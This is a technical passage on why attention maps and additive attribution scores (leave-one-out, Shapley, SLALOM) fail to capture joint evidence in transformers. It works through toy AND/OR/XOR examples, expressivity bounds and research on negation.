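In the first text, "The key is in the blue bag" and "The blue bag is in the car" together place the key in the car. This is an AND, since the answer requires both sentences. In the second, two sentences each mention that the meeting is on Tuesday. This is an OR, since either one is enough. The third text starts with a lamp that is off, followed by "Ann flips the switch" and "Ben flips the switch". If $v$ is the probability of the answer "on", this is an XOR ("exclusive or"), because the lamp is on after one flip and off again after two.

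The last row of the table is for comparison. It describes two sentences that each contribute half of the answer independently of the other.

| Case | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(12)$ | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | −2 |
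| Additive | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |

Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 for AND, OR and the additive case alike, so a reader can tell that both sentences contributed to the answer, but not whether the answer would stay the same without one of them. For XOR the values are 0 and 0, the same as for two irrelevant sentences. Ann's sentence adds 1 if it enters first and subtracts 1 if it enters second, which averages to zero.

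The first three rows have different leave-one-out scores, but other situations can produce the same scores. Two irrelevant sentences each score 0, as the two Tuesdays do. Two independent facts worth one point each both score 1, as the key and the bag do. In the XOR case, both scores are negative, as if each flip counted against "on", although either flip alone would turn the lamp on.

The keep-one score of token 1, $v(1) - v(\varnothing)$, is the effect of having only that token. With two tokens, the Shapley value is the average of the keep-one score and the leave-one-out score, and the interaction is the leave-one-out score minus the keep-one score. For AND, the keep-one score is 0 and the leave-one-out score is 1. For OR, these scores are swapped, so averaging removes the only difference between the two cases. This is also why the first section needed both a deletion test and a reverse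 test to distinguish its four kinds of evidence.

For two tokens, the interaction together with $v(\varnothing)$, $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ determines all four outputs. Longer texts can also have interactions among three or more tokens, which take additional numbers to record.

### Why deleting tokens one at a time misses copies

If a text states a fact $k$ times and any one statement is enough, each copy has a Shapley value of $1/k$ and a leave-one-out score of 0. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers three AI agents that all deliver the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent has a Shapley value of 14/3, or about 4.7, but a leave-one-out score of 0. Leave-one-out can also miss only part of the credit. In another example from the paper, the reference scores of three agents were 3, 11 and 0, and the leave-one-out scores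 were 0, 8 and 0.

Deleting two tokens at a time would expose a pair of copies, but not a set of three. A document of 100 sentences has 4,950 sentence pairs and 161,700 triples, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical.

What a model learned in training can also duplicate evidence in the supplied passages. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examines whether attribution methods can identify which of these two sources a claim in the model's answer came from. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. Leave-one-out scores reached between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models. Removing all the passages at once did better, at 0.619 to 0.751, but was still far from reliable. If the model learned the fact in training, it can give the same answer without the passages, whichever source it used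 the first time.

ContextCite, an earlier method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that fits additive scores to random ablations, scored 0.507 on one of these models, indistinguishable from guessing. Random ablations that hide half the text can reveal two copies when both are in the text, as the previous section showed for the two Tuesdays. They probably fail here because deleting text cannot remove a copy in the model's memory.

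Leave-one-out tests also shape the data that researchers use to judge attribution methods. Yuan and colleagues looked at a benchmark of questions about pages. The benchmark's makers masked each element of a page and labeled the one whose removal hurt the answer most as the correct source. They then filtered out ambiguous cases, including ones in which the page repeated the information. The share of questions with repeated information fell from 21% to 12%. A method that handles redundant evidence badly therefore looks better on this benchmark than it would on the original questions.

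Yuan and colleagues describe a system that masks the region a model cites and withholds the answer if masking has no effect. When the document repeats the fact elsewhere, masking one copy may have no effect, so the system can withhold a correct and well-supported answer.

### How far off additive scores must be

The table shows only that two popular scores fail. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the error of every possible choice of numbers. The proof concerns self-attributing networks, whose output is by design a sum of contributions from parts of the input. In a per-feature network, each contribution comes from a single feature, such as one token.

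They measure how well the contributions predict the effect of inserting features into an empty input. If $\alpha_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, the insertion error for a set $S$ is

$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Bigl|\,v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Bigr|$$

The total insertion error is the sum over all subsets. A matching deletion error compares the contributions of the deleted features with the drop in output from the full input.

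The insertion theorem is about functions made of two overlapping products. The smallest example has three sentences: "The key is in the blue bag", "The blue bag is in the car" and "The phone is in the blue bag". Let $v$ be the number of objects, not counting the bag, that the model can locate in the car. With $x_i = 1$ if sentence $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, $v = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$. No sentence increases $v$ on its own, but the second increases it when combined with either of the others.

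The smallest possible total insertion error for this text is 2. Scores of 0, 1 and 0 achieve it, giving all the credit to the second sentence, about the car, and none to the sentences about the key and the phone. These scores wrongly predict that the second sentence alone places one object in the car, and that the whole text places one instead of two. The Shapley values, 1/2, 1 and 1/2, add up correctly for the whole text but are wrong for all six smaller combinations of sentences, with a total error of 4.

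For larger numbers of features, You and colleagues write the search for the best scores as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Every linear program has a companion problem, the dual, and any valid solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the error. They computed the minimum error for up to 20 features and fitted exponential curves to the results. On these curves, each added feature eventually multiplies the total insertion error by about 1.22. For the deletion error on a plain AND of all features, the factor is about 1.94. They conjecture that the exponential growth continues beyond 20 features.

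For the plain AND, a short calculation confirms the conjecture, though the paper does not include it. By symmetry, it is enough to consider equal scores, and for an even number $d$ of tokens a score of $2/d$ each is optimal. The total deletion error is then

$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$$

which is 1 for two tokens, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty.

These totals look alarming mainly because the number of subsets doubles with every token. The average error per subset falls from about 0.25 for ten tokens to about 0.18 for twenty. For two overlapping products of 12 tokens each in an 18-token text, giving every token a score of 0 produces a total insertion error of only 128 over 262,144 subsets. Those scores are right for 99.95% of the subsets, because almost all subsets lack at least one token from each product, but they are wrong for the complete text, which is what people want explained. We can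 therefore learn little from the growth rate about how bad a particular heat map is. The firmer result is that the minimum error is above zero, so no choice of scores is right for every subset.

The limit applies to additive explanations in general, including those that come from attention. The minimum is over all possible numbers $\alpha_i$, so the limit holds whether they come from attention weights, gradients, ablations or a careful person. You et al. describe the features in these functions as correlated, but the proof relies on the function multiplying them, not on statistical correlation.

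Scoring groups of features removes the error. In the example, the first and second sentences get a score of 1 as a group, and so do the second and third. If a group's score counts only when all its members are present, the predictions are correct for every subset. You et al. prove that a function with $m$ such products needs at most $m$ groups for zero insertion and deletion error.

This guarantee assumes that someone already knows the right groups, and redundant evidence may require many of them. The OR of two tokens is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which needs three groups with scores of 1, 1 and −1. In the same form, an OR of three copies needs seven groups, and an OR of ten copies needs 1,023. A network can also learn its groups from data, which a later section covers.

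### Why a transformer does not add up its words

Additive scores would still do little harm if language models were nearly additive. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers cannot be, using a proof that requires only repeated words.

Suppose the input is the word "perfect" repeated $k$ times. All the keys are identical, so softmax gives each position a weight of $1/k$. All the value vectors are identical too, so their average is that same vector, and the head's result is the same for one "perfect" as for ten. The feed-forward block then receives the same input, so the vector at every position is again identical, and the argument repeats in the next layer. The final output therefore does not depend on $k$.

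In an additive model, each further "perfect" changes the output by that word's weight. A transformer of this kind can match the additive model only if the weight is zero from the second position on. This result holds for any number of heads and layers, and for additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position. In the notation of this section, repeated words behave like an OR, since the first copy has the full effect and the others add nothing.

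The proof assumes a transformer with no information about the order of the tokens, although real models do have it. It also treats the special token that models such as BERT place at the start of a text as an ordinary word. This second simplification matters because a start token can make the result depend on the number of copies of "perfect". If the start token has the same attention score as "perfect" and a value vector of zero, the share of attention on "perfect" is 1/2 for one copy, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. A later block could in principle convert that share back into a count.

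In response to the point about word order, Leemann and colleagues argue that a network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that there are far more texts than a network of realistic size can represent separately. This rules out storing a correction for each text, but a network might instead learn a general rule. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than this argument.

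The experiments used artificial texts made from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst". The sum of the weights in a text determined the log odds of a positive label, which is the logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative". BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, three small older transformers, were trained on these labels and then tested on repetitions of "perfect". The correct output rises by 1.5 with each repetition, but the transformers' output stayed almost constant, and more layers didn't help. Such texts hardly ever occur in the training data, but this does not fully explain the result, because simple networks without attention roughly followed the correct line after training on the same data.

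This also distorts Shapley values. Leemann and colleagues computed them for the repeated word "perfect" and got values above the true weight of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. The output hardly changes with length, so each copy's share of it shrinks as the text gets longer.

### Two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose a replacement for additive scores called SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model). It gives each token a value $u_i$, which is the output for a text made of that token alone, and an importance $s_i$, which determines how much the token counts next to others. The predicted log odds for a text are a weighted average:

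$$F = \sum_i w_i u_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" has a value of 0.3 and an importance of 0, and "perfect" has a value of 2.5 and an importance of 2. The weights are then 0.12 and 0.88, and the prediction for "the perfect" is 2.24. "The" is slightly positive by itself but has almost no influence next to a word with higher importance.

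Leemann and colleagues also give the outputs of a real four-layer BERT model for five very short texts. The additive model in the table has a separate weight for each word at each position, chosen to fit the first four rows. In SLALOM, the two words have equal importances.

| Text | BERT | Additive model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
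| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

To fit "perfect perfect", the additive model has to give "perfect" a weight of zero in second position. That zero weight then cannot offset "worst" in the last row. SLALOM fits every row closely with fewer parameters.

The advantage also holds on real reviews. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words and used each method's scores to predict the change in output. A version of SLALOM fitted to such deletions had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method.

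Yet a weighted average has a limit of its own. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so replacing every value by the largest one can only increase the sum:

$$\sum_i w_i u_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i \max_j u_j \;=\; \max_j u_j$$

Likewise, the prediction can never fall below the smallest value. A text's score therefore always lies within the range of scores its words would get alone.

A weighted average therefore cannot reproduce AND, because the sentence about the key and the sentence about the bag each have a value of 0, so any weighted average of them is 0, while the true output is 1. Adding the rest of the prompt as a third token with a value of 0 doesn't change this. For XOR and OR, both sentences have a value of 1, so the average is 1, which is wrong for XOR (true output 0) but exactly right for OR (true output 1).

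SLALOM can also fail when evidence is spread across a text. Suppose that each of four complaints in a restaurant review has a value of −0.5, and that a model's output for the whole review is −2. An additive explanation fits this accumulated evidence perfectly, but SLALOM can't go below −0.5. SLALOM is suited to evidence that repeats, and neither method can represent two facts that are useful only together.

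Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases, clauses or sentences. Transformers do not have this limit, because their feed-forward blocks process the average further and can respond to a combination of tokens.

### An impossibility theorem with different conditions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) is a better-known negative result that concerns a different weakness, although it seems to make the same point. It covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, a popular way of computing Shapley values, has both properties,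 as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

Suppose that someone wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output, and has only the scores to go by. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of a correct verdict in the two cases. Bilodeau and colleagues take each at its lowest over all the models in question and prove that, for any rule the person might use,

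$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof works by changing the model far from the input of interest. If a single feature has the value 1 and a baseline of 0, a complete score must equal $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature increases, while another's rises to 1.5 when the feature is 0.5 and then falls to 1. The feature gets a score of 1 in both models, but near the actual input, raising it increases the first model's output and lowers the second's.

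This example has only one feature, so the problem cannot come from joint evidence. The theorem requires features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and a range of possible models wide enough to include such bends. A token that is either present or absent does not meet the first condition. If there is only one such token and the baseline is its absence, a complete score equals the effect of deleting it. The theorem also does not apply to average attention, because attention weights add up to 1 whatever the output is.

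The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did clearly better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets. None of the datasets contained text, so the experiments offer little evidence about language models.

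Their practical advice applies more widely. They recommend deciding on the exact question, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For a model with ten features and an output that changes only gradually, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which the output depends on the features, with no false alarms. Text can require far fewer runs. A single run with both Tuesdays deleted shows whether the answer depends on them, as long as someone already suspects those two words.

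### Whether the scores can still rank tokens

Defenders of additive scores can reply that few people use a heat map to predict the output for every subset of tokens. Most users want to know which words to look at, and an approximate ranking may be enough for that.

The experiments on SLALOM partly support this reply. Leemann and colleagues ranked the words of film reviews by different scores, added them to an empty text, highest-ranked first, and measured how quickly the model returned to its original prediction. SHAP and SLALOM both averaged 0.032, where lower is better. SHAP was clearly worse only at predicting how much the output changes when words are removed. Two other additive methods ranked the words less well. LIME, which fits additive scores to random deletions, averaged 0.094 because it did badly on GPT-2, and Integrated Gradients averaged 0.502. Film reviews also suit additive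 scores, because many of their words support the prediction independently.

Whether a ranking identifies joint evidence depends on the score it uses. Shapley values rank both sentences near the top for AND and for OR, which meets the weaker standard from the first section, but they miss the two flips of the switch. Leave-one-out scores identify the key and the bag but miss the two Tuesdays. Keep-one scores do the reverse. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a paper on a method for choosing which pieces of a context to keep, reports that in practice leave-one-out is reasonable when computing time is limited, but less accurate and less robust than Shapley values.

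Even a correct ranking can lead to a poor choice of text. Suppose a summary earns 3 points for reporting a fire and 1 point for reporting its cause. Two source sentences report the fire and a third gives the cause, so their Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. If there is room for only two sentences, the two highest-ranked ones repeat each other and earn 3 points, while one report of the fire plus the cause would earn 4. Choosing the second sentence well requires knowing what it adds to the first, and the three scores do not show this.

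## Where a transformer combines tokens

An attention map lacks much of the joint evidence from several tokens even before a method adds up its weights to get per-token scores. The map has a weight for every pair of positions in each head and layer, but a transformer also combines tokens inside the vectors at single positions. The weights in later layers show which positions the model reads from, but not what has gone into the vectors there.

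### Two facts on the way to one answer

Take the text "The key is in the blue bag. The blue bag is in the car", followed by the question of where the key is. A model could link the two facts in many ways. One possible route, simplified to three layers, is this:

1. In layer 1, the position of the first "bag" gives a high weight to "key", and the position of "car" gives a high weight to the "bag" before it. The vector at "bag" now contains information about the key, and the vector at "car" contains information about the bag.
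2. In layer 2, the last position of the prompt, which has picked up "key" from the question, matches the first "bag" and copies "blue bag" from there.
3. In layer 3, the query at the last position therefore looks for the blue bag. It matches the position of "car", and the head copies "car", which becomes the answer.

In layer 3, nearly all the attention weight is on "car" and almost none is on the first sentence. But if the first sentence had put the key in a red box, the query would have been different and the weight would have gone elsewhere. The weight on "car" also depends on "blue bag" in the second sentence, because information about the bag reached that position in layer 1. The weight therefore reflects a match between the two sentences, even though it is assigned to a single word in one of them.

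Attention rollout corrects for some of this mixing, but it tracks only what the heads copied, so it can't show that "blue bag" determined where the last position attended. Showing this requires tools that trace the computation of queries and keys, which a later section covers.

The feed-forward block can then combine evidence in ways that no attention weight reflects. Suppose that a head gives a weight of 1/2 to each of two positions, and that the value at each is 1 if the sentence there states its fact and 0 if a neutral sentence stands in its place. The head's result $m$ is 0 with neither fact, 1/2 with one and 1 with both. A feed-forward block can turn $m$ into any of the three patterns from the previous section:

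$$\text{AND} = \max(0,\,2m-1)$$
$$\text{OR} = 2m - \max(0,\,2m-1)$$
$$\text{XOR} = 2m - 2\max(0,\,2m-1)$$

As $m$ goes from 0 to 1/2 to 1, the output is 0, 0, 1 for AND; 0, 1, 1 for OR; and 0, 1, 0 for XOR. All three functions use the same value vectors and attention weights of 1/2 and 1/2. Whether the answer needs both sentences or only one depends entirely on the feed-forward block's matrices.

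With more than two possible flips of the switch, the lamp is on if the number of flips is odd, a property called parity. Equal weights on all the sentences are still enough for the attention step, because the number of flips can be calculated from the average. But the step after attention has to compute a more complex function as the text gets longer. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) proves this for the case where that step is a rational function, meaning a ratio of two polynomials. The number of heads multiplied by the degree of the function has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

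### Full stops that stand for a sentence

In a model that reads from left to right, the full stop is the first position with access to the complete sentence before it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether the full stop's vector contains that sentence. They took this vector from five layers in each of seven language models and trained a separate small transformer to write out the preceding text from the vector alone.

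For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the small transformer got every word right at every layer tested. It typically got every word right in over 85% of cases for lists of three to five nouns, and in over 50% for sentences with more varied grammar.

The simple sentences were an easy test, because 80 occupations and 16 verbs allow only about 100,000 of them, and the vectors have at least 1,600 components. Still, the small transformer had to distinguish "The captain helped the baker" from "The baker helped the captain", so the full stop's vector contains both the words and their order.

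McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the presence of the sentence does not prove that the language model uses it. Their editing experiments are more direct evidence of use. They altered a network's internal vectors to move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words consistently lowers the performance of language models. This is consistent with models storing content at those tokens, but the drop could also occur because text without punctuation is unlike most of their training data.

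McCoy and colleagues also built a small transformer in which the part that writes the output can read only the vector at the first letter of the input. That vector has to hold the whole list, which the part that builds it can read in full. The network learned to copy and to reverse lists of up to six letters almost perfectly. Because the output part has only one position to read, its attention to the input always has a weight of 1 on the first letter, no matter which letter it is about to write.

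The same applies to names that span several tokens. In "Palm Coast", "Coast" is the first position that can contain information about the whole name, so a high weight there may reflect the city rather than the word "Coast".

Different ablation methods can give conflicting scores for such a token. Deleting a full stop from the text may give it a score near zero, because the model can gather the sentence's content at the next word instead. Lowering the attention to the full stop inside the model, as AtMan does, may give it a high score, because this can cut off the content of the whole sentence. Both scores would be correct, since deletion measures the effect of the punctuation mark and AtMan measures the effect of the vector at its position.

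### Attention sinks

A token can also get a high weight when no token is relevant to the head, as happens with attention sinks such as the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The head's attention weights must still add up to 1, and putting most of the weight on a token with a short value vector adds very little to the result.

In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every text that starts with that token. It can't contain information from the rest of the sentence. A full stop later in the text could be an attention sink or could hold information collected from earlier tokens, and the attention weight on it doesn't show which.

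Contribution weights can help identify sinks, because they take the value vectors into account. But if a full stop makes a large contribution, we still don't know which words of the sentence its content came from. The same full stop might be a sink for one head and a source of content for another, because each head computes its own value vectors. Some of the punctuation marks that AT2 wrongly highlighted in the hidden-password test may have been sinks, and others may have held the content of irrelevant sentences.

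### What one layer can find: pairs and triples

Some combinations are beyond a single attention layer, whatever weights it learns. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, studied this with two puzzles about a list of $N$ whole numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Match2 asks, for each number, whether some number in the list completes a pair whose sum is a multiple of a fixed number $M$. Match3 asks the same about triples:

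$$\text{Match2}_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ x_i + x_j \equiv 0 \pmod M \ \text{ for some } j$$
$$\text{Match3}_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod M \ \text{ for some } j, k$$

With $M = 12$ and the list 3, 9, 1, 4, 7, the answer to Match2 is yes for 3 and 9, which add up to 12. The answer to Match3 is yes for 1, 4 and 7.

One attention head can solve Match2. The construction treats each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and chooses queries and keys with the dot product

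$$q_i \cdot k_j = c\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (x_i + x_j)}{M}\right)$$

The dot product reaches its maximum, $c$, exactly when the sum is a multiple of $M$. For the number 3 in the example, the dot product is $c$ with 9, $0.5c$ with 7, and negative with the rest. If $c$ is large, softmax puts almost all the weight on the match. Queries and keys of length 3 are enough even for very long lists, provided their precision grows slowly with the size of the numbers.

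The construction also needs a blank token, because the head's attention weights sum to 1 even when there is no match. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), which adapts the idea to triples, gives the blank option a value of 0 and the same score as a perfect match. With $\beta$ matches, the head's result is about $\beta/(\beta+1)$, which is 0 without a match and 1/2 with one. The blank is an attention sink by design, and a high weight on it means that there was no match.

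Match3 is different. Let $m$ be the length of the queries and keys, $p$ the number of bits per stored number and $H$ the number of heads. Sanford and colleagues proved that, for long lists, a single layer cannot solve Match3 if

$$m\,p\,H \le \frac{cN}{\log\log N}$$

for some constant $c$. The layer therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the list.

The reason lies in the form of an attention head's result. Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, each hold half of the list, and both know the query. The result is

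$$o = \frac{\alpha_A + \alpha_B}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B}$$

where $\alpha_A$ is the sum of Alice's value vectors, each multiplied by the exponential of its attention score, and $\lambda_A$ is the sum of those exponentials. The terms $\alpha_B$ and $\lambda_B$ are the same sums for Bob. Alice can therefore tell Bob everything he needs with one short vector and one number per head.

But Match3 can require checking every number in Alice's half against every number in Bob's. If the third number is 1, for example, they need to know whether one of her numbers and one of his add up to one less than a multiple of $M$. Sanford and colleagues showed that a layer able to answer such questions would also let Alice and Bob compare two long lists of zeros and ones to see whether both have a 1 in the same place. That comparison requires at least as many bits of communication as each list has entries, so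 a short summary can't be enough.

This proof allows the feed-forward block to compute any function but limits the precision of the numbers. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) removes the limit on precision and restricts the size of the feed-forward block instead. Even with infinitely precise numbers, one layer fails unless the number of heads, the length of the vectors or the size of the feed-forward block grows as a power of the list's length. One of the two restrictions is necessary because, without either, a head could give every position the same weight and pack the entire list into the digits of one number, and the feed-forward block could then do the search.

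### Deeper models

This line of work has not settled whether more layers would help with Match3. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that they would not, unless the width, depth, vector length or precision grows as a power of $N$, but they support this only with a heuristic argument. The argument with Alice and Bob fails at the second layer. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that, for any division of the input into equal halves, some small two-layer transformer computes a function that requires Alice and Bob to exchange at least $N/2$ bits.

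*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit for deeper models that read from left to right, but for a different task, in which the model applies $L$ functions one after another. For any fixed number $L$ of layers, the model's vectors must grow as a power of the text's length to do this task, and one more layer makes it exponentially easier. The result supports the general idea that depth limits how many steps a model can take, but it does not settle the conjecture about Match3.

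The conjecture also has a little experimental support. In *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations*, Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 1,000 parameters to decide whether a list of 16 numbers contains a triple whose sum is a multiple of 64. Standard attention performed worse than two methods that process triples directly, even as they added training data and layers. However, testing a single list length can't show how fast the required size grows, and a network may fail to learn a function it could represent.

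### When the model finds the triple but the map doesn't show it

The impossibility result probably matters little for ordinary language. Sanford and colleagues point out that a subject, verb and object usually appear close together, and that a model can join two of them before adding the third. They describe two easier versions of Match3 that a small transformer can solve, and both reveal more about attribution than the hard version.

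In one of them, two members of the triple must be neighbours. For the list 3, 9, 1, 4, 7, layer 1 adds neighbouring numbers and stores 1 + 4 = 5 at the position of 1. Layer 2 then solves Match2 by pairing 7 with the stored 5. The answer for 7 is right, but the attention in layer 2 puts its weight on the position of 1 and none on the position of 4, although both numbers are in the triple.

In the other version, all three numbers must lie within a short window. The head gives equal weight to every position in the window and writes each number into its own slot of the result. For a window of five, each weight is 0.2, and the result at the position of 1 is (0.6, 1.8, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4). The feed-forward block can recover the five numbers from this vector and find that 1 + 4 + 7 = 12.

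Replacing the 7 with a 6 changes the answer for 1 from yes to no, but all five weights remain at 0.2. The attention map is the same for every list, so it contains no information about which numbers form the triple, even though the model computes the answer correctly. In the hard version of Match3, a small layer can't find the triple at all, so better attribution would not help.

A head can also assign its weights to pairs of positions instead of single positions. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that one layer of such a mechanism, which they call Strassen attention, can solve Match3 at a fixed size. A map of these weights could in principle show which two numbers completed a triple. But for a text of 1,000 tokens, that map has a million weights per position and head. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also reduce the computing time from the order of $n^3$ to about $n^{2.37}$ with a shortcut that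 never computes the individual weights, so the map requires a separate calculation.

### One query for two words

Standard attention compares one query with one key at a time, which makes it awkward to search for two words at once. *Multi-Token Attention* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Where did Alice see the rabbit?" The model can put "Alice" and "rabbit" into one query vector, but this takes up some of its limited capacity. It can also use a separate head for each word, but standard attention has no step that combines the two heads' attention maps to find where the words occur together.

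Suppose the first sentence of a text mentions only Alice, the second mentions Alice and the rabbit, and the third mentions only the rabbit. Let each head give a sentence one attention score, 4 for a mention and 0 otherwise. The "Alice" head then gives the three sentences weights of about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.01, and the "rabbit" head gives them about 0.01, 0.50 and 0.50. On average, the two heads put only about half of their weight on the right sentence, the second. If we add the two heads' scores before softmax, the scores become 4, 8 and 4, and the second sentence gets a weight of about 0.96.

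Multi-Token Attention combines scores in a similar way. Its main step replaces each attention score with a weighted sum of the scores for nearby queries and keys:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\sum_{i'}\sum_{j'} \theta_{i'j'}\,\frac{q_{i-i'}\cdot k_{j-j'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The model learns the coefficients $\theta$ separately for each head during training. It uses only queries at or before the current position. A second step mixes the attention maps of neighbouring heads.

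Golovneva and colleagues tested the main step on a toy task. The input is a series of blocks of $N$ random letters, followed by $L$ query letters. The model has to find the block that contains all the query letters, in any order, and then write out the whole block or only its first or last letter. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the error rate, in percent, over three training runs with $L = 2$.

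| Letters per block | Required output | Standard attention | Multi-Token Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Whole block | 51.6 ± 43.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| 5 | Last letter | 1.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| 8 | Whole block | 31.2 ± 50.3 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| 8 | First letter | 28.9 ± 24.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| 8 | Last letter | 58.4 ± 46.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The spread between runs suggests that standard attention has trouble learning the task, whereas Golovneva and colleagues take the high error rates as a sign of an inherent limitation. A mean error rate of 31.2% with a standard deviation of 50.3 points is roughly what would result if two of the three runs almost solved the task and the other failed on about 90% of the examples. Standard attention also came close to solving the version with five letters per block and the last letter as output. It can evidently represent a search for two letters, even though it doesn't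 reliably learn to do so.

The benefit also appeared in language models with 880 million parameters. When Golovneva and colleagues hid six messages in a text of about 2,000 tokens, standard attention retrieved 44.7% of them and the full version of Multi-Token Attention retrieved 63.0%.

Combining tokens improves search but makes it harder to attribute each attention weight to one token. In these language models, every fourth layer combines up to 6 queries with up to 11 keys, so a single weight can depend on 66 dot products instead of one. A high weight on "rabbit" may therefore be due to "Alice" occurring a few words earlier.

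## Negation, phrases and grammar

Joint evidence often comes from two or three neighbouring words, such as a negation and the word it reverses. Short phrases are a convenient test for heat maps because a reader knows what each word does and can compare that with its score.

### Two negative words in a positive review

Take the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Let $v$ be a model's sentiment score, above zero for praise and below zero for criticism. Suppose we mask "never", "fails" or both, leave the other words in place, and get these invented results:

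| Text the model reads | $v$ |
|---|---|
| Her acting … … to impress | 0 |
| Her acting never … to impress | −1 |
| Her acting … fails to impress | −1 |
| Her acting never fails to impress | +1 |

Adding "never" first lowers the output from 0 to −1. Adding it after "fails" raises the output from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. Its Shapley value is the average of −1 and 2, or +0.5, and "fails" has the same value. The interaction between the two words is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 0 = +3.

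A heat map of the Shapley values therefore shows two mildly positive words, although each is negative alone. A reader would infer that the review stays mildly positive without one of them, but it turns negative. The reader might also conclude that the model wrongly treats "fails" as praise, and look for an error that doesn't exist. Leave-one-out scores are +2 for each word. They correctly show that the praise depends on both words, but not that either one alone is criticism. The missing information is in the interaction between the words, which methods such as *SPEX* (2025) search for in longer texts.

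No other pair of scores would do better. With scores $a$ and $b$, an additive explanation is off by $e_1 = -1-a$ for "never" alone, $e_2 = -1-b$ for "fails" alone, and $e_{12} = 1-a-b$ for both. Whatever $a$ and $b$ are,

$$e_{12} - e_1 - e_2 = 3$$

so the sizes of the three errors add up to at least 3, the size of the interaction. The Shapley values reach this minimum, with errors of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.

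Measuring the output on another scale doesn't help either. On any increasing scale, "never" alone and "fails" alone still give a lower output than the fully masked text, and the complete review still gives a higher one. An exact additive explanation would therefore need two negative scores with a positive sum, which is impossible.

### How a model attaches "not" to a word

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside models given prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Not" can go with any concept, so the word alone doesn't indicate which animal to name. They wrote 648 such prompts, each paired with a version without the negation, and compared the probabilities of two candidate answers.

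Six open models preferred the right answer on 92–97% of the prompts without negation, but on only 45–58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the negation moved the model's preference towards the right answer in 95–98% of the pairs, but often too weakly to change which answer it preferred.

A heat map of average attention can mislead readers about a model's mistake. Suppose a model completes "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". If "cannot" has no colour, readers may conclude that the model overlooked it. A more faithful map would probably give "cannot" a negative score, because the word made "bird" less likely relative to the right answer, but not by enough to change the output. Average attention can't show this because its scores are never negative.

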